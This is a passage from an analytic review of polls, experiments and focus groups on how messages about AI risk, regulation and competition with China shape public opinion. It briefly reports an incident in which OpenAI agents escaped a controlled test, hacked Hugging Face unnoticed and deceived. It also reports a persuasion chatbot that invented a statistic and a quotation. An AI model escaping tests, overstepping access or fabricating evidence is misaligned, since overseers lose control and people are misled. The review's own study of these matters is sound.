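| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, all nine would have gone up only about once in 512 times. This group had not started with lower estimates than the other participants, so they weren't just catching up. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence.

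### Wilson's four explainers

Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. He recruited 80 of them through Prolific, and the other 20 were friends and family. They spent about three minutes in total reading the text and answering the survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The scores below run from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more".

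| Explainer | Average time | Concern | Support for regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI pursues goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| A child hires someone to run a huge company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story did best on both questions, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Wilson mistakenly cites a Cohen's f of 0.228 as evidence that the reading had a moderate impact on concern. In his analysis, Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero even if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

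The answer options were also unbalanced. People could choose slightly, moderately or much more concerned, but had only one option for less concerned. Someone answering at random would have a 60% chance of choosing a "more concerned" option. Random answers would average a score of 1, compared with the actual average of 1.5.

### Why these designs overstate the effect

People who attend book talks aren't typical of voters, and those who fill in a second survey on the way out may be the ones who found the talk most worthwhile. If the roughly 91 people in the Harvard audience who didn't fill in the second survey hadn't changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience would have been about 3 points instead of 6.

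Without a control group, the Harvard survey also can't rule out that some people revised their estimates only because the first survey had made them think about the question.

Wilson's pilot also had no control group, and he did not measure concern before the reading. He asked people afterward whether the text had changed their concern, so they had to recall their earlier views and work out what had changed them. Readers who were already frightened might choose "much more concerned" just to express their fear.

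Respondents can also guess which answer the researcher wants and give it to be polite or helpful. Psychologists call the resulting changes demand effects. The Harvard audience answered anonymously, which helps, but had just heard a speaker argue for one answer for an hour. A fifth of Wilson's sample came from his friends and family, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

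A favourable rating of an argument may mean little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll of about 570 Americans, who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the risk again. One was a decoy with a heading that presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text only said that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

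Probability estimates distinguished the real arguments from the decoy somewhat better, since the decoy ranked third from last at raising them. The real arguments raised the estimates by only about 1.3 points on average, with 20% of people moving up and 15% moving down. An appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. One commenter suggested that the text's mention of experts' estimates of around 5% may have lowered the estimates of people who had started higher.

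In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. The results may differ because Soares could reply, which would be an advantage of a long conversation over written arguments, but the two groups were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

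### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022 it asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or video, and asked again. *Paper Summary* reports that the average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and that videos were more effective than articles.

The group tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article raised it by about 4. Longer articles and more trusted outlets tended to raise estimates more. But only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in many other ways, so the results don't show that lengthening an article makes it more persuasive.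 These studies had no control group either.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a better test, an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three full articles. All three articles explained how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

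All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, and 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The hopeful and frightening articles slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them.

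This is the strongest evidence here that an explained warning can change policy views. Demand effects could have inflated the result, because people who read the article had a much better idea of what the researcher might want than the control group did. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment can't show how much the explanation added, because it didn't include a short slogan for comparison.

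Comparing two equally alarming texts is one way to reduce demand effects. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people each read one story about an AI harm, told either through a single victim or through statistics. Concern rose after both kinds of story, but more after the stories about victims. Both groups could guess that the story was meant to worry them, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the rise itself. However, most of the stories were about harms such as deepfakes, not extinction.

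### Specialists who don't know the arguments

If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, it should do so among AI specialists too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many didn't know the main concepts.

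| Concept | Know it well or fairly well |
| --- | --- |
| The alignment problem: getting AI to pursue human values | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: controlling systems more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to do what a wiser humanity would want | 8% |

Specialists who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Worry may also lead people to read the research. AI safety researchers, whose job is to know these terms, made up about 9% of the sample and may account for much of the pattern.

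Field tested the idea by randomly giving the specialists one of four passages. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but none of the warnings had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

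Respondents rated Russell's passage most favourably. In written comments, some objected to the reasoning itself, especially to projecting past progress into the future. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Explaining the argument again is unlikely to persuade someone who understands it but thinks it lacks evidence.

### Conversations with voters

Campaigners who talk to voters in person report more interest than the polls suggest. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is by a volunteer who canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate in a 2026 Democratic congressional primary. About 90% of the voters had the full conversation about AI, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue in roughly 160 hours of canvassing. But many of them had already stopped to read a campaign flyer, and the volunteer judged who had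 been persuaded.

The volunteer also used a mild version of the argument, with phrases such as "we could lose control over it", and thinks that telling people everyone will die soon would demotivate them. One commenter doubted that voters took even the mild version as intended. The commenter argued that most people understand losing control of AI to mean that companies and employers use it in ways ordinary people can't influence.

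*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes interviews with people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them at their front doors. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on developing AI far smarter than humans, only two wanted it to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible. The paper lists ways an interviewer can affect such answers, such as offering people only the two or three options that seem closest to their views. When asked about politicians who support "limits on developing more powerful AI", some people seemed to miss the word "limits" and objected. The interviews show that strangers will discuss the subject, but did not test whether an argument changed their minds.

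Chatbots could hold such conversations with far more people. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, describes a chatbot that answers people's doubts about extinction risk, but reports ratings from only 24 people. A commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, another post about the chatbot, found that it had invented a statistic and a quotation from a real paper. So even if it changes minds, it may do so with false evidence.

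Experiments on other subjects give mixed support to the idea that longer arguments are more persuasive. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 Americans talked to an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice and raised support for pro-immigration policies, but only by about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations. In *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) reports on research in which long conversations with chatbots persuaded people no better than a single basic argument.

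*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, used a design that would work well for studying extinction risk. Some people had a three-round conversation with an AI about their belief, others read a single message from it, and a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. Researchers could change the subject to extinction risk and add a fourth group that reads only a slogan, to measure how much more persuasive an explanation is.

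Convincing more people that AI could cause extinction may not add much political pressure, however. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two. The Harvard audience did call the risk a global priority, but neither that survey nor Wilson's pilot recorded whether anyone later acted on it.

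## Transparency, technical safety and competition with China as messages

A campaign for AI rules can argue for transparency or technical safety without mentioning extinction. Transparency means requiring companies to disclose how they build and test their systems, and technical safety means requiring them to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Opponents often reply that such rules would let China take the lead in AI.

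No published survey appears to have asked the same people to rate messages about all six subjects (extinction, catastrophic risk, child safety, transparency, technical safety and competition with China), so any comparison must draw on studies that asked different questions. The closest is a University of Maryland survey that covers about four of the six.

### Arguments rated by the same respondents

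The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the wording and results of a survey of 1,202 American adults conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. For each proposed policy, respondents read short arguments for and against it, rated how convincing each argument was, and then said whether they favoured the proposal. The table shows shortened versions of 13 of the arguments. The party columns give the percentage of each party's respondents who found the argument very or somewhat convincing.

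| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **For testing AI before use** | | | | | |
| AI could harm millions, so treat it like a new drug | 39% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 74% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 40% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 79% |
| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands | 47% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 78% |
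| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 45% | 82% | 85% | 83% | 72% |
| AI treats some groups worse than others | 33% | 77% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| **For disclosing how AI was trained** | | | | | |
| Tests of a program's outputs will miss some problems | 30% | 78% | 81% | 78% | 69% |
| Companies may have collected the data illegally | 36% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 74% |
| **For labelling deepfakes** | | | | | |
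| A fake video can ruin someone's reputation | 56% | 84% | 87% | 84% | 75% |
| **For a treaty banning autonomous weapons** | | | | | |
| A swarm of drones could kill thousands in a city | 48% | 81% | 81% | 83% | 75% |
| **Against these proposals** | | | | | |
| Testing: too much caution will hurt innovation | 20% | 60% | 65% | 57% | 53% |
| Testing: officials will insert their own bias | 25% | 69% | 73% | 69% | 59% |
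| Disclosure: the government can't search property at will | 24% | 66% | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Treaty: AI weapons are accurate, and countries that don't sign will gain an advantage | 22% | 60% | 65% | 58% | 52% |

Every supporting argument scored between 77% and 84% on the combined ratings, so those ratings are little help in choosing a message. The "very convincing" ratings differed more. On that measure, arguments with recognisable victims, such as people whom a computer accused of fraud, did better than general ones about prevention. The technical argument for disclosure, that testers can't try every possible output, did worst.

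A transparency campaign would probably do better to begin with people whose data a company took without consent. Even that argument scored only 36%, well below the argument about ruined reputations. People may understand more easily why a fake video needs a label than why a regulator needs a summary of training data.

Republicans and Democrats differed by no more than 3 points on any supporting argument in the table. Republicans were somewhat more receptive to the opposing arguments, especially the one about innovation. Independents rated the arguments on both sides lower, perhaps because they were less interested in the subject. Nearly half of them had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI.

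The drones argument is a catastrophic-risk message. The argument against the treaty is the only one in the table about rival countries, but it doesn't name China. It also claims that AI weapons would be more accurate than soldiers, so its score can't be attributed to fear of falling behind. Respondents didn't rate an argument about extinction, but they had all read an introduction mentioning experts who fear uncontrollable AI and others who think those fears are exaggerated. That introduction could have affected every later rating.

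The nearest evidence on child safety and extinction is the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which children came second and extinction last among six themes. But their study included no messages about transparency, technical safety or China, and a MaxDiff score can't be converted into the percentage of people who find a message convincing.

### Support for a law and the force of an argument

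In the Maryland survey, 83% found the first argument for testing convincing and 60% found the reply about innovation convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing (83 + 60 − 100). People can call an argument convincing because it makes a fair point, without changing their position on the issue.

After reading arguments for and against each proposal, 79% of respondents favoured testing AI before use and 74% favoured disclosure of training information on request, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These majorities are more impressive than those in an ordinary poll because respondents had just read several objections. But the survey didn't ask for their views before they read the arguments and had no group that read none, so it can't show whether the arguments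 changed anyone's mind.

Comparison with an earlier version of the survey suggests that support for a policy can change independently of how convincing people find an argument. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. Slides from the same project by Voice of the People (2024) show that 86% of Republicans found the argument about harm to millions convincing. That share fell to 83% in 2025, while support for testing rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats.

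The 2025 survey covered all adults instead of registered voters, which may account for some of these changes. The change from a Democratic president in 2024 to a Republican one in 2025 may also have contributed. The proposal let the government run the tests or approve someone else to run them, and people may trust their own party more with that power. Support for disclosing training information to the government also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. A campaign that expects the party in power to change might do better to emphasise independent testers and public disclosure.

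The researchers could measure an argument's contribution by omitting it for a random half of the sample and comparing final support between the halves. With 601 people in each half and support near 79%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 points, so a survey of that size would reliably detect only fairly large effects.

### Polls on safety testing

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, which the institute presents as evidence that support persists when the framing changes. But the questions also differed in the policies and alternatives they described, so the range doesn't reflect framing alone. National-security testing of the most capable models got 59%, while mandatory standards got 78% when the only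 alternative was no regulation.

Two similar questions in the institute's poll give little sign that the popular comparison of AI to medicine adds much support for formal review. When the institute offered a choice between formal review "like new drugs" and a light touch, 68% chose review. When it asked only whether people supported a formal review before release, 65% did. The difference is smaller than the poll's 4.2-point margin of error, and the two questions had different formats.

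Control over AI was even more popular. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (with a 5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats), and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it (a 1-point gap). Technical-safety messages can therefore mention loss of control without obviously alienating Republicans or Democrats.

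However, people agree with a statement more readily than they support a policy presented with an objection. The off-switch question gave no details of how the switch would work. It might mean restricting access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from its users, or cutting the power to a data centre. A voter could agree without considering the drawbacks of any of these. A campaign for a specific measure should expect less support.

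The evidence for 84% support for safety testing is less clear. Safe to Say attributes the figure to an AI Policy Institute poll of 3,969 likely voters in February 2026, but doesn't give the question or the alternatives. The institute's June poll found 71% support for mandatory testing before release. The difference may come from how the questions were worded, so it isn't evidence that support fell over the spring.

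A sample message on another Safe to Say page claims that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats agree that AI needs testing standards. These figures match the Maryland survey's 2025 results for pre-testing. If they come from that survey, they refer to programs that make decisions about loans, jobs, medical coverage and benefits. In that case, a legislator who used them to defend tests for bioweapons or loss of control would be applying them too broadly, although the June poll provides separate support for such tests.

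Safe to Say also advises campaigners to say "standards" instead of "regulation", claiming that one word can change support by 9 to 20 points. This advice is based on the Potential Energy Coalition's research on climate change. It may carry over to AI, which would be simple to test directly. Researchers could describe the same testing law to everyone, call it "safety standards" for one random half and "regulation" for the other, and compare support. With 1,000 people in each half, a 9-point difference would be easy to detect.

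### Five policy messages in Britain

Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* describes a December 2025 survey of British adults and dial tests of five policy messages. Messages about copyright protection, infrastructure investment and worker safeguards scored between 71 and 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a concrete plan did well while people were listening, but when people thought about them afterwards, their appeal fell sharply and split along party lines. A campaigner who looked only at the live scores from a dial test might therefore choose a message that people soon turn against.

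Five messages that also differed in subject are too few to establish a general formula. A message about protecting workers may score well because people care about workers, whatever its structure. Still, the Maryland ratings fit the same pattern. The argument about health insurers named who was responsible and who suffered, and more people found it very convincing than found the general arguments for prevention very convincing. For transparency, the equivalent would be a message naming a company that hid a dangerous test result, the people it put at risk, and a law that would have made it publish the result.

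In the British survey, Diffusion.Au also presented regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology. Even most supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred this case to a pro-business alternative, and it was the only framing in the survey that appealed to both Reform and Green voters. The result shows which case people preferred, but not that either increased support for regulation.

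In the British survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Most people already agree with a message that only repeats the need for laws. Explaining who would enforce those laws, and how the enforcer would stay independent of the industry, might address their distrust.

### Three messages about China

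Three messages appeal to fears about China but support different policies. "Slow down and China wins" is an argument against domestic rules. "Secure our chips" is an argument for keeping advanced hardware away from rivals, which a government can do while regulating its own companies. "Agree limits with China" is an argument for a treaty. A campaigner therefore can't infer which policy Americans want from a poll showing that they worry about Chinese AI.

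The chips message has its clearest support among Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats backed export controls on AI software and hardware, the widest party gap in the study. Engagious (2026) also found that conservatives worried more than liberals that China would gain control of chips and use them against the United States. Neither result shows whether an argument about chips changes anyone's view of safety rules at home.

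Support for international limits is also high when people hear what the limits would be. Kull and colleagues found in 2024 that about three-quarters of voters favoured an international organisation with intrusive powers to monitor large AI projects. In 2025, 74% of the Maryland respondents, including 75% of Republicans, favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons, after most had found the arguments against it convincing. Support for coordinating with allies on AI standards was lower in the June poll, at 55%, but that is a different proposal, and some people might think it would restrict the US without restraining China.

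*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which respondents in seven countries, including the United States and China, judged hypothetical AI policies with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred international to national regulation, and safety to innovation. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This helps campaigners answer the claim that only Western publics want rules, but public opinion has limited influence on what the Chinese government would sign. The experiment did not vary the arguments for the policies.

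### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe tested arguments in an experiment in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. All respondents read that the United States and China were beginning a race to develop AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Some then read one of three short news articles.

| Article | Main argument | Person quoted |
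| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Each statement included a drawback, which makes it a better test than asking whether cooperation sounds good.

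The articles mostly made little difference, except that the one about arms-race risks reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Agreement was weak to begin with, so even a small drop on the scale would be a large percentage. For example, if the scale ran from −2 to +2 and people who saw no article averaged 0.5, a 27% fall would be about 0.14 points, or 3% of the scale's range.

The common-humanity article also warned of a catastrophic war, but had no clear effect. Musk may have been a more persuasive source than Hawking on this subject, or the appeal to humanity may have weakened the warning. The difference could also be due to chance, since three articles and two statements give six comparisons, any of which could be significant by chance alone.

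Respondents didn't automatically see a conflict between competing and cooperating. Support for cooperation was almost unrelated to support for more military investment, with a correlation of −0.05, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. People who read about arms-race risks were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that campaigners need to explain how military investment would make cooperation less likely.

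Respondents were also unsure that cooperation would happen. On average, they gave the two countries a 48% chance of cooperating to make AI follow human values and a 40% chance of cooperating to prevent AI surveillance that violates privacy. Advocates of a treaty have to address this doubt as well as the dangers of having no treaty.

The experiment predates ChatGPT, export controls on advanced AI chips, and DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that topped American app-store charts in January 2025. Someone reading the same pro-nationalist article today would know much more about what AI can do and would probably have already heard its argument from politicians.

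### Safety against the lead over China

Recent polls have mostly asked people to choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), the polling firm Change Research describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans chose stricter rules than opposed them. An earlier poll reported by TIME found similar scepticism about racing ahead without domestic regulation.

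A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 also found that most people put safe development first (73%) rather than staying ahead (23%). In an AP-NORC poll the following month, about eight in ten people called human control of AI highly important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports the same order of priorities in a March poll. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI guardrails, commissioned that poll, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

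Most Americans want both AI safety and American leadership in AI, but they choose safety when a pollster makes them give up one. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that spring, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters supported both keeping the lead and slowing China's AI development. In June 2026, only 22% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership was not too important or not important at all.

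The result of a forced choice depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Similarly, safety might do less well against "staying ahead of China with basic safeguards" than against an option that doesn't mention safeguards.

A forced choice also makes respondents accept that there is a trade-off. In Swartz's question, stricter rules *potentially* meant losing the lead, while politicians who oppose those rules usually present the loss as certain. A campaigner in a debate could reject both versions by arguing that export controls would preserve the lead, or that a treaty would bind China too. The poll didn't test whether voters would believe her, or whether they would believe an opponent who replied that China would cheat.

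People can still choose safety in a poll after the China argument has weakened their support for it. An experiment could measure that effect by randomly dividing voters into three groups. Suppose support for mandatory safety tests is 78% in the group that reads only the case for them, 66% in the group that also reads that tests would let China win, and 74% in the group that reads the case, the objection and a reply about chip controls.

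Safety wins easily in all three invented groups, but campaigners still have reason to address the objection, which lowers support for safety by 12 points. The reply restores 8 of those points. With 1,000 people in each group, both differences would be larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. A campaign could repeat the test with a reply about a treaty to see which reply restores more support.

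## Conservatives and liberals respond to AI warnings in summer 2026

A Republican can want an off switch for powerful AI without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to make the possibility of catastrophe more believable in two rounds of dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Warnings from technology executives failed to convince the conservatives, but an account of a real break-in by AI agents was effective with both conservatives and liberals.

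### A script in four parts

The script that Engagious recommend after the two rounds moves from the present to the future, and then to what the government should do.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | An OpenAI system escapes a test, hacks others and deceives |
| Future problems | People cause catastrophic harm with AI; people use AI to gain control over others; AI by itself threatens humans |
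| Government action | The Department of Energy tests AI systems; companies report worrying incidents; companies keep a "kill switch"; the US tightens export controls on AI chips; states may pass safety laws if Congress doesn't; citizens get more say over data centres |

Engagious chose most of this order before they began. They expected that a speaker who first acknowledged people's current worries would gain enough credibility to bring up catastrophe, and could then turn to regulation. They hadn't expected to need a real example in between.

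Engagious also had to change the part about current problems. In the first round, the claim that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it applied to them, although many worried about AI's effect on children's education. In the second round, Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which people can agree with without admitting anything unflattering about themselves. The new claim scored much better, especially with liberals.

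Participants also heard an optimistic script arguing the other side. They didn't believe the promises of longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and they doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is weak evidence of how the safety script would do in a real debate, since an AI company's speechwriters might make a better case. The optimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested did slightly reduce demand for political intervention.

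### From executives' warnings to a real break-in

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

While Engagious was rewriting the script, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first.

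In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, a simple account of the break-in replaced the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many reacted with horror. Engagious report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say participants no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering.

The story also reminded people of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious suspect that the new script encouraged this with its open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. People can make such comparisons and still take the danger seriously. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job brings up *Terminator* and adds that "people relate to that". But someone who mentions a film may also think of the danger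 as fiction, and Engagious don't say how often participants meant it that way.

The break-in is better evidence for some of the script's future problems than for others. It shows that AI agents can get out of a test and attack a company without anyone telling them to, which is a failure of control. It also suggests what a criminal could do with similar agents. It is weaker evidence for human extinction, which would require many further steps. Engagious reports that the future problems became plausible as a group, so it is unclear whether participants came to believe that AI could end humanity or only that it could do serious damage.

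### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding may matter more to a campaign for one of these measures than the success of the Hugging Face story. People also have other reasons to support each measure. Someone worried about power bills may want a say over data centres, for example, and someone who distrusts China may want tighter control of chips.

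Belief in catastrophic risk could still matter once a measure meets opposition. A voter who supports testing as a sensible precaution might give it up on hearing that it will eliminate jobs, while a voter who fears disaster might not. The six measures are also fairly mild, and none would stop a company from training a more powerful model. A campaign for a pause may need people to believe in catastrophic risk.

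Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present problems and future risks. In both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some in the second round expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

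National polls fit the finding about conservatives. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The parties differed by 19 points on that question, but by only 5 points on a guaranteed off switch in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. An off switch is unusually easy to support, though, so other specific measures may divide the parties more.

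Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They apparently objected to America acting alone, so a campaigner might answer them better by proposing a treaty than by offering more evidence that AI is dangerous. These were only some of the men in one of the four types of group, but most Republicans in the University of Maryland survey also favoured a treaty, in that case on autonomous weapons.

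### Other explanations for the second round's success

Engagious compared two sets of focus groups without a control group or random assignment to scripts. The participants, the script and the date all changed between rounds. The script changed in at least three ways, adding the break-in, the point about dehumanisation and the admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That admission alone might have won over sceptics.

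The difference in dates is probably the smallest of these problems. The rounds were only about two weeks apart, and most participants in the second hadn't heard of the break-in, so it can't have alarmed them beforehand. But other news about AI could have affected them.

The number of participants matters more, and Engagious don't report it. Suppose 20 conservatives took part in each round, and the number who found catastrophe plausible rose from 6 to 12. That would be a jump of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29. The margin would be wider if participants influenced one another, as people in a discussion do.

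Engagious also doesn't publish dial scores, so readers can't check how large the "sizable" effect was. Some improvement was likely anyway, because some of the arguments that do worst in a small test do badly by chance, and their replacements will tend to do better.

Engagious does not appear to have tested the order of the script either. They planned from the start to begin with current problems, and they describe no group that heard about catastrophe first. The order may be good advice, but the only evidence for it is that one script in that order was well received.

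Even so, the main finding is believable. Noah Wilson often heard the objection that feared disasters never come. A real incident counters that objection more directly than a prediction by a chief executive, whom people may have reasons to distrust. The first-round contrast between liberals and conservatives is also a little more reliable than the contrast between rounds, because both sides heard the same script on the same two dates.

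A survey experiment could test the break-in story cheaply. Researchers would write two versions of a script that differ only in the passage supporting the claim about catastrophe. One would use executives' warnings and the other the break-in. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference among conservatives, they would need about 390 conservatives to read each version. A third version with neither passage would show whether the executives' warnings help.

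### How many Americans think AI threatens humanity

If the Hugging Face story is as persuasive as Engagious reports, the incident might have changed opinion nationwide. Several polls that autumn included questions about AI and human survival, but the thresholds in those questions differed widely.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Public First asked them how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether the risk of extinction was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad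 for society, oppose more data centers*. The table also includes the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the poll Jain described, which predates the break-in.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October (registered voters) | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
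| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Politico/Public First, September | A significant risk or near certainty that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain, May to June (registered voters) | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The 73% and 33% figures could both be true of the same public, since around two-thirds of Americans accept that the danger exists and around a third think it is large. Common Dreams accurately quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", but 26 of those 63 percentage points come from people who called the risk moderate.

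The polls in the last two rows asked different groups of people different questions, so the figures don't show a rise from 27% to 33% after the break-in. Someone can think a risk is high without thinking the outcome is likely.

According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Politico's poll found similar concern in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. More than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk, and the share was close to two-thirds in Britain, France and Canada.

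### Little change after the break-in

The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is the best check on whether opinion moved, because the pollsters asked it both before and after July 2026. In October 2026, 62% of voters agreed, which CNA reports was roughly the same share as in August 2025.

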